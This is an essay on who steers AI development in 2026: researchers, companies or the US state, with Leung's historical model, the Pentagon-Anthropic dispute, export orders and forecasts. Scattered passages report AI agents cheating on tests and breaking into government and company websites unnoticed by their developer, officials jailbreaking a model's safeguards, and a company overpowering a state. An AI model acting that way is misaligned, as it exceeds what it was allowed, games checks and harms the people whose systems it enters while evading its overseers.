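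Also in September, more than 20 researchers published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow. Exame (2026) reported in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* that the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. An official could use such a date to judge how soon a law has to take effect. But the paper came out in the same month as Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the agreement on a US-China incident channel, so it would be very hard to trace any decision to the paper unless the decision-makers said it had influenced them.

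### Expert advice and public pressure

Researchers can take a concern to officials directly, which depends partly on trust, or try to reach them through the public. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, the highest figure for any group but only one point above the US military.

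In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers trusted scientific and international organisations most, and had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in national militaries. A government advised by AI researchers may therefore hear much more support for international bodies, and much less for military control, than it would from voters.

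Both surveys are old and predate the events of 2026. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2025 found doubts about the main alternatives to researchers. It found that 62% of the public and 53% of AI experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Majorities of both groups also doubted that American companies would develop AI responsibly.

But politicians don't necessarily act on advice they trust. In September, when Amodei and Altman were both calling for a slowdown, Alberto quotes Trump as refusing because "whoever wins AI wins". He announced joint guardrails with China only after midterm elections in which AI had been a major issue. This timing doesn't prove that voters changed his mind, because the tech outages at home may also have done so.

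Public pressure may also produce a law about the wrong problem. Voters can see rising electricity costs on their bills, but few could say what a test for dangerous hacking abilities should include. Once politicians want a law, an expert who knows may be able to write that part of it. Incidents helped make state politicians want one. New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot".

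### Replaceable staff and divided experts

One objection is that a company can replace employees who refuse to work on a project, perhaps with people who worry less about safety. AI systems may soon make them easier to replace. Suppose a tenth of a company's researchers refuse to work on a new model. If people do all the research in equal shares, the company loses a tenth of its research capacity until it hires replacements. If AI systems do 80% of the work and can continue without the researchers who refused, it loses only 2%. Anthropic said in June that Claude was already writing most of the company's new code, so employees may not have long to use their bargaining power.

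The remaining people could instead become harder to replace. If 20 researchers supervise thousands of agents and five leave, the company has to slow down or let more agents run without proper supervision. A single employee, even one who does little of the work, can also report that a company skipped a safety test. But a company with fewer employees has fewer potential witnesses, and whistleblower laws can help only if someone saw what happened.

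The other objection is that experts disagree too much to guide anyone, since a politician could find a respected scientist to support almost any view of the risk. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

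This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that scientists will settle the debate, but it doesn't make expert influence impossible. The physicist Edward Teller supported missile defence throughout the 1960s, and the two superpowers signed the treaty anyway. A smaller group that agreed on a policy and had access to both governments was enough. AI researchers can also make a joint request without agreeing about the danger, as the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did. They were able to agree because the request left the details open, but that would also let a government claim to have met it without doing much.

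## Whether control passes from companies to the state

People who want to influence AI companies and people who want to influence Washington mostly agree about who currently decides which models to train and release. They disagree about who will decide once AI is much more powerful. If the government has taken over by then, a company's managers may need its permission for everything important, and someone who spent ten years earning their trust would have less influence as a result. If companies are still in control, the rules that someone spent those years helping to write in a Senate office may barely affect the main decisions.

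Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), treats AI as a *strategic general purpose technology*, meaning one with many uses, great economic value and large effects on national security. Leung, who later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, argues from history that the politics of such technologies follows a fairly predictable pattern, at least in the United States.

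### Leung's model

The model has three actors. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers. Firms want profit. Researchers (for Leung, people at universities and non-profit institutions) want to do research. These goals stay the same, but each actor's power changes depending on money for research and development, the ability to innovate, the authority to make laws, and public concern about the technology.

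In the first phase, *emergence and promise*, nobody knows what the technology will be worth, so private investors stay away and the state pays university and government laboratories to do the work. The second phase, *commercialisation and proliferation*, starts when products begin to look profitable. Private money replaces public money, companies overtake the laboratories, and the armed forces start to want the companies' products. In the third phase, *consolidation and contestation*, a few large firms dominate the market and come into conflict with the state. This phase often starts when a sudden accident or misuse frightens the public, which gives politicians a reason to regulate.

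As the technology matures, the state depends more on firms but also conflicts with them more often. It needs their products because its own laboratories have fallen behind, but it wants to keep those products from foreign rivals, while the firms want to sell them worldwide. A firm's technical lead therefore gives it bargaining power, but also gives the state a stronger reason to use the law against it.

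Leung says she started the model from earlier scholarship and general intuition, then refined it using three historical cases, all of them American. Because she used these cases to refine the model, they can't test it independently, and her predictions about AI are a better test.

### Aerospace and biotechnology

The dates in this table are Leung's. The entries are a rough summary of who had the most control in each phase.

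| Technology | Emergence | Commercialisation | Consolidation and contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991: the state | 1992–2000: the state, while firms gained ground | Since 2001: the state, mainly as a customer |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979: researchers, with state money | 1980–2000: firms | Since 2001: firms, under tighter rules on dangerous germs |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980: the state, until researchers broke its monopoly | 1981–1990: the state, through export rules | 1991–2000: the state lost control to firms; since 2001: firms, with some secret state access |

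The American state never lost control of aerospace, even after private companies began doing most of the work. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, became SpaceX's first outside investor in 2004, and NASA later awarded over $8.2 billion in contracts for commercial crew flights. When Leung was writing, the Pentagon was the commercial satellite industry's largest customer.

The main conflict came in the 1990s. Two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate failed Chinese launches of their satellites. Congress feared that China had learned how to improve its missiles, and in 1998 put commercial satellites back under the strict export rules for weapons, where most stayed until 2014. The companies accepted the change quietly. According to Leung, the industry was generally submissive because much of it couldn't survive without government orders.

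Aerospace differs from the model because the other conflicts hardly appeared. Researchers worked on whatever the state or their employer wanted, and there was little public backlash against firms that sold to the military. The law also constrained firms tightly from the start instead of becoming stricter over time. More recently, the state's dependence on SpaceX has become a problem. In June 2025, during a quarrel with Trump, Elon Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carried American crews to the space station, but he backed down within hours.

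In biotechnology, researchers set many of the early rules. The precautions they agreed on at Asilomar in 1975 became conditions for federal research grants the following year. Firms gained control after 1980, when the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms and Congress let universities own and license inventions they made with federal money.

In 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress required laboratories that kept certain dangerous germs to register. The National Institutes of Health increased its biodefence spending from $53 million in 2001 to $1.9 billion in 2007. Leung expects a shock like the anthrax attacks at the start of the third phase.

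But the state didn't take over the industry. More than two dozen committees shared responsibility for biosecurity without a common plan. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, so the Pentagon had less reason to demand help from biotech firms than from rocket makers. Leung also observes that the public hardly noticed most of these firms. Small ones sold themselves to large ones before becoming famous, and the large ones were better known as drug or farming companies. The model predicts that public concern will constrain firms more over time, but that was less likely here because people rarely worry about companies they haven't heard of.

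### How the state lost control of encryption

Cryptography is the strongest evidence against expecting control to pass to the state. In the early 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, employed most of the Americans who could make and break strong codes. In 1977 the government adopted a public encryption standard based on an IBM design. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, and the NSA had helped settle on a length of 56 bits, which critics thought short enough for the agency to break.

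University researchers ended the government's monopoly on cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over an open line, and a team at MIT soon designed a practical system based on related ideas. An NSA employee warned the researchers' professional society that spreading such work abroad might break arms export law. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a professor's patent application, then lifted it after protests. The NSA eventually settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send it their papers before publication.

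Companies began selling encryption in the 1980s, but US law treated it as a weapon, so they needed a State Department licence to export it. The NSA advised on the licences. Many companies didn't want to maintain a strong product for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, so the export rules kept encryption weaker in the US too.

These rules began to fail once software could travel over the internet. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996.

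In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly while letting the government obtain a copy of every key. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use its encryption without giving the government a usable key.

By then the limits on exports looked increasingly pointless. The strongest encryption that companies could easily get permission to export used 40-bit keys, and in January 1997 a student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. A 1999 survey counted 805 encryption products, many of them strong, from 35 countries outside the US. American firms complained that the limits were driving away customers without keeping anything secret, and a majority of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

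In May 1999 an appeals court added to the pressure by ruling, two votes to one, that the licensing rules violated freedom of speech, because programmers express ideas in source code. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review.

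Encryption doesn't fit the model's general pattern, in which the state increasingly restricts the spread of a technology as it matures. The state gave up its main restriction on encryption at the height of the third phase. Anyone could copy the software, foreign firms sold substitutes, and a rich industry needed strong encryption to sell online.

Leung splits the last phase of this case in two. In the second part, which begins in 2001, the state partly recovered by working in secret. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, that included covertly influencing the design of commercial products. The government did worse when it made demands in public. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the demand after paying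 a third party to unlock the phone.

Frontier AI should be easier to control than encryption was, as long as companies keep the models on their own servers. A company can switch off its own model in minutes, whereas nobody could recall the encryption program PGP after Zimmermann put it online. Training a frontier model also takes huge numbers of expensive chips, while Zimmermann wrote PGP on a home computer. Open-weight models are much more like encryption, because the US government can't recall copies that have already been released and Chinese developers offer substitutes.

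### Leung's predictions about AI

When Leung wrote her thesis, she thought AI was still in its second phase. The table compares her predictions with events up to December 2026.

| Prediction from 2019 | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Laws will constrain AI firms more | California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but Congress hasn't | Mostly right |
| Firms will face more pressure to serve defence and security | The Pentagon demanded Claude without Anthropic's restrictions | Right |
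| Some firms will refuse to work with the state on ethical grounds, while others sell to it with few qualms | Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons, but Anthropic served the Pentagon with conditions | Partly right |
| Researchers will lose political influence | Universities train hardly any leading models, but company employees drew wide attention in 2026 | Mixed |
| The state will control AI's development and spread more, through tools such as export controls | Controls on chips since 2022 and an export order against two models in 2026 | Right, with reversals |

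This is a good record for a forecast made before ChatGPT existed, though some of the predictions were fairly safe. The United States had almost no law aimed at AI developers in 2019, so "more constraint" was almost certain to come true. Predicting export controls was bolder, because many people then thought of AI as software that could not be stopped at a border. But the US government has sometimes loosened its controls, as when it approved H200 sales to China and abolished Biden's controls on exporting model weights.

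The prediction about researchers is hard to judge because Leung defines them as people outside companies but also predicted that the employee protests of the time would not lead to lasting influence. University researchers fit the prediction better than company employees do.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic asked for mandatory rules and the White House preferred voluntary ones, whereas in the model firms want freedom and the state wants control. The outcomes of disagreements between the two sides help show who is gaining control.

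| Case | What the government wanted | What the companies wanted | Legal basis | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract | Claude for all lawful uses | Two exceptions | Two laws on supply-chain risk | Neither side gave way |
| June suspension | No access for foreigners | To keep selling the models | Export control law | Anthropic complied, and the suspension lasted several weeks |
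| Screening before release | An early look at new models | Expert testing without a legal duty | Agreements, with no law requiring them | Developers cooperate but may refuse |
| White House Accord | Promises without a new law | Binding rules, in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic | None | The companies accepted voluntary steps |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was willing to work for the military. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and that September insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it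 then dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. The company refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion. On February 27, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they meant to remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain.

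The Pentagon excluded Anthropic instead of carrying out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors also could no longer use them in Pentagon work.

The government relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed about whether they apply. One, a military procurement law, covers adversaries who might sabotage a system. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under this law, ruling that Anthropic had enforced its contract in good faith and wasn't an adversary. The judge also found that the Pentagon had violated the company's freedom of speech.

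The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive.

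This reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making nerve gas. If that training counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could exclude almost any developer over something its models won't do. It would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security, but judges are usually reluctant to second-guess such findings.

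On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The administration opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

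So far, holding out has meant that the Pentagon is giving up a model it wanted and Anthropic has lost a customer. The contract was small for Anthropic, with a total value of about 0.3% of the annualised revenue that Reuters' source gave in August, though the share would have been larger in February because revenue was growing quickly. The ban on contractors probably puts more pressure on Anthropic than losing the contract does, because so many large companies do some work for the Pentagon.

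### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June the Commerce Department also acted against Anthropic, on the grounds that Claude might give foreigners too much help. This was nearly the opposite of the Pentagon's earlier objection that Claude would refuse orders.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the public version, with safeguards that limit its help with hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to selected users, including organisations that defend computer systems. Their predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of software flaws, and Anthropic had shared it with only about 200 organisations, including the US government. So while the Pentagon was removing Claude because it considered it a security risk, other officials were working with Anthropic on its most powerful model.

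On June 12, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a *deemed export*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

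Although the order was about foreigners, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day. Sorting customers by nationality would have been difficult, partly because many companies had connected the models to software that sends requests automatically. The shutdown cut off a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use.

Officials had reportedly found ways around Fable 5's safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. When the company reviewed a demonstration, it saw the model find a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports the company's warning that the same standard would halt almost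 every new release in the industry. Anthropic may have been right about the demonstration, but a skilled hacker could use the same technique to find serious flaws.

Anthropic obeyed the order before arguing against it, as most companies would, because breaking export law can lead to criminal charges. But the order didn't require it to stop training models, and its American employees could still use these two models. This kind of order would have little effect if a company kept its best model off the market and let only Americans use it to build the next one. Such an order could also make a model less safe if the engineers who maintain its safeguards are foreigners and can't use it.

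### Screening before release

In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, American agencies tested it with Britain's AI Security Institute, private security groups and Anthropic's own staff. Together they spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its protections, and by Anthropic's account, nobody found a universal jailbreak. The Commerce Department's order came only three days after the release. Officials may have learned something new in those three days, or the testers may have had concerns but no power to delay the launch.

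No federal law requires a developer to let the government test a model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed in August 2024 to let an institute inside the Commerce Department do such testing. The newer screening by intelligence agencies also depends on the developer's consent.

Screening gives the government early warning of what a model can do. Developers get testers with classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and have less reason to fear an unexpected problem after launch. The suspension of Fable 5 shows how damaging such a problem can be, so developers may feel they have to agree to screening even though it is voluntary. The dispute over British testers' access suggests that the White House can get companies to cooperate without a formal order.

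We would learn more from a case in which American testers asked a developer to hold back a profitable model and the developer disagreed. A developer gives up little by cooperating while the testers mostly suggest fixes that it can make before the planned launch.

### The White House Accord

When Amodei and OpenAI called for binding rules in September, Trump offered a voluntary agreement instead. He signed it on September 29 with leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies would set up internal controls and a team to prevent unintended intrusions, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee read its reports.

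Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Some companies have already taken similar steps. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company that breaks its promises. Listed companies also hire their own financial auditors, but they have to publish the auditor's opinion, and regulators inspect the audit firms.

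The White House wanted to calm public fears about AI without holding back an industry that was lifting the stock market. The companies got a common set of promises, which may help those that fear less careful rivals will undercut them. But Amodei evidently wanted more. The day before he signed, he brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. At the White House, he said the way to deal with the risks was still under discussion.

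An earlier set of promises didn't survive a change of president very well. In July 2023 the Biden administration began collecting voluntary commitments from companies on security testing and information sharing. After Trump won the 2024 election, journalists asked 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments, and only a handful would comment publicly, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Many of the companies had made progress on testing by then, though they might have done so without the commitments.

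On October 4 Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members, including the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security matter, which fits Leung's predictions. But the Force has no publicly known power to license models or block their release.

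The Justice Department set up its own task force, which Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes. It focuses on criminals and foreign states that misuse American AI. It has absorbed an older group that challenged state AI laws, and it is supposed to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". A larger role for the state doesn't always mean more control over companies, since much of this task force's role is to protect them.

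On December 3 officials and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the Accord, as CNA (2026) reported:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controlling its models.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the first review by an independent committee of its board.

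The dates make it easier to tell whether a company is keeping its word. But the auditors are due to arrive a month before the standards they will presumably check. Each company also sets its own standards, so a lax company could pass an audit by setting low ones.

### Stopping, directing and understanding

It seems much easier for the US government to stop a company from selling a model than to make the company build a different one. An official can order a company to switch off a model and easily check that it has done so. Making a company build a model takes far more cooperation. If a court forced Anthropic to retrain Claude for the Pentagon, its engineers would have to do the work, and some might resign. The Pentagon would also have to find out whether the new model behaved as intended.

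Which actor an outsider should try to influence therefore depends partly on what she wants. The US government is a good choice if she wants officials to be able to pull a dangerous model off the market quickly. To make models honest or have them refuse illegal orders, she still needs to influence the people who train them.

The government is weakest at understanding AI systems. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. According to Görgen, OpenAI hadn't noticed the intrusions, and an independent laboratory called Transluce discovered them. So OpenAI's agents may have been inside the Commerce Department's website around the time the department was suspending Anthropic's models, and its legal power over AI companies didn't help it detect them.

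Companies don't fully understand their systems either, but they have evidence that the government lacks. Görgen cites a New York Times report that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI employees had warned managers about poor monitoring during tests. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. An inspector inside the company might have heard these warnings. An auditor who reported only to the board might have heard them too, but the government might never have found out.

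A government that can stop models without understanding them will sometimes stop the wrong ones. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the June order disrupted a great many users with very little safety benefit. Better testers could help a government avoid such mistakes and challenge what a company says about its own model, so influencing who works on government testing may matter as much as influencing new legislation.

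### What would settle the question

By December 2026 companies still made most of the important decisions, and the government had shown that it could interrupt some of them. The following developments would be strong evidence that control was passing to the state:

- A developer wants to release a profitable model, government testers object, and the developer has to wait until they are satisfied.
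- Congress or the courts let officials control training and internal use as well as sales.
- The government makes a developer change how it trains a model and has the staff to check the result.
- Agencies receive the full audit reports and punish a company for what they find.
- The state pays for most frontier training or runs it on its own computers.

There would be stronger evidence that control had passed to the state if a government power over AI companies survived a change of president, or if a company that could afford to fight that power lost in court and then obeyed. A single emergency order wouldn't be enough, since governments often take powers in a crisis and give them back.

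Evidence that companies will keep control would look more like the history of encryption. A court might limit the use of export law against AI models, or open-weight models might become so good that suspending an American one would achieve nothing. The government could also become so dependent on one developer that it would not dare exclude that company. If the full appeals court overturns the designation of Anthropic, companies will find it easier to refuse the Pentagon's terms. If it upholds the designation, the Pentagon still won't have Claude on the terms it wanted, but the next developer may be less willing to refuse.

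## How the speed and route of AI development change the ranking

Whether companies or the state end up in control depends partly on how much time is left. A government with ten years can write laws, hire experts and fight appeals, but a government with one year has to rely on the powers and people it already has.

Many disagreements about which actor matters most come from disagreements about how AI will develop. Two people may agree on everything about the European Commission and Anthropic, yet one focuses on the Commission because she expects transformative AI in 2050, while the other focuses on Anthropic because he expects it in 2028. The ranking also depends on whether companies keep their best AI for their own research, how many developers are near the frontier, and whether armed forces take over AI development.

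### When forecasters expect it

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group has changed its mind quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecasts for an easier milestone by more than a year, but in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed them.

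In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this date is a target rather than a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

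| Source and date | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
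| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Target: March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Combining the experts' two median views gives only about a 40% chance by 2050.

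In November, the AI Futures group moved its dates earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's benchmark scores, compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast, which is also the figure Lifland and colleagues take from the report. Three months earlier, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

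But the estimate is shaky. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.1, AI would hardly be speeding anything up. Since a single report moved the forecast this far, another could reverse the change.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes the case for expecting slower progress. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person only about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

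A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, which is Kokotajlo's estimate for METR's benchmark, it would reach today's benchmark figure in about 20 months, compared with five years if it doubled once a year. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which suggests the slower rate. However, an AI that often fails when it works alone can still greatly speed up research if people check its work.

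### What can still change by 2028

If the AI Futures group is right, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive while Donald Trump is president and before a student who starts a doctorate now has finished it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect it later, probably after six more US presidential elections, by which time most of today's AI executives will have retired.

If advanced AI arrives soon, people who already hold power and can use it quickly will have more influence. OpenAI's managers stopped training their best models within days of finding a problem, and the Commerce Department needed only one order to make Anthropic switch off two models. Congress matters less, except through legislation that is nearly finished, such as the chip provisions in the defence bill. A new regulator or international body might not be fully staffed in time for the important decisions.

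Sam Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* borrows the term *crunch time* for a period of 1 to 20 years in which people might make the most important decisions about transformative AI. Clarke warns against waiting until then to learn how to make policy. If crunch time has already begun, people who spent the past five years getting to know officials are much more useful than newcomers. Clarke also thinks people who care about the long-term future should probably put less effort into governing transformative AI if it is very far away.

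*Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* sets out an argument from early 2022 that EU legislation matters especially little if AGI is less than about 5 years away or more than about 40. A law doesn't have time to change how the industry works in under 5 years, and after 40, new technology, ideas and institutions have replaced the ones it shaped.

The AI Act's history supports the lower limit. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and could enforce its duties for general-purpose models only from August 2026, five years and four months later. If a law proposed in December 2026 took as long, the Commission could enforce it from April 2032. That would be after most of the dates in the table but well before the Forecasting Research Institute's median.

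The lower limit applies only to laws not yet passed. Rules already in force can affect a company next month, so the objection doesn't apply to the AI Act or California's frontier AI law, even on a very short forecast. The 2022 collection makes a similar point in reply to a commenter who doubted that the EU could act quickly. It concedes that an American president has a clear advantage if AGI calls for a one-off intervention within three to six months. The EU has no equivalent of an executive order, but an agency that already had a mandate to inspect AI systems wouldn't need one.

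The imagined agency would have spent more than 20 years auditing AI, whereas the EU's AI Office will have had enforcement powers for 17 months by the end of 2027. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found the office short of staff in 2025, and at least two employees left for Britain's AI Security Institute that year. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, thought the office's compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people.

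If advanced AI is expected soon, a job enforcing the Act therefore looks better than a job drafting its successor. *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024) recommended both kinds of work. One of its suggestions, joining a national authority such as the Dutch data protection regulator, would do less to influence frontier AI, because the AI Office oversees frontier models itself.

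### AI that nobody outside the company can buy

Anthropic's speed-up came largely from AI that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Employees who used the most capable one thought they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These are informal self-reports, and Anthropic's overall progress sped up by far less than 12 times. Human researchers remained in charge.

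Suppose a model like these makes the decisive advances in AI research a year before the company sells anything based on them. During that year, customers can't refuse to buy the model, and the European Commission has no product to take off the market. The Brussels Effect is weak for the same reason, and a group of smaller states that offered access to its combined market in exchange for an audit would have much less to bargain with.

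Control over chips still gives influence, because a company needs chips to train a model whether or not it sells the result. The Netherlands and Taiwan therefore lose less influence than Australia, and the American officials who write export rules lose very little. Cloud companies can also see how many of their chips a developer is using, though not necessarily what for. Laws that cover internal use still apply, including parts of California's law and, if Congress passes it, the rewritten FRONTIER Act.

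Officials can't use these levers well if they don't know what is happening inside the companies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside frontier labs (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also defended Anthropic's decision to redact much of METR's report, arguing in part that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

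That is a fair reason, but METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that nobody else can check. A government inspector with a duty of secrecy could examine the same evidence without passing it to Anthropic's rivals.

Access also lets outsiders challenge a company's view of itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' main report, and thought Anthropic had already passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential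 RSI in 2027*.

A company can't go without revenue for long, because it has to pay for its chips, but it may earn plenty by selling a weaker model while it uses a stronger one internally. Influence that works through the market will weaken most if the decisive period lasts only months, because a company could get through it without releasing its best AI.

### One leader or many

If one developer is far ahead, its executives and the government with legal power over them matter much more than anyone else. Clarke argues that if the main danger comes from misaligned AI agents, governance should focus on the first actors to build them. Persuading the developer in fifth place to test more carefully would achieve little. Cotra also assumes a large lead in arguing that a company could overpower a state.

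But theft could wipe out such a lead. Lifland and colleagues warn that if American developers train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. In that case, the leading company's security staff would be among the most important people in AI, and China would matter a great deal however far behind its own developers were.

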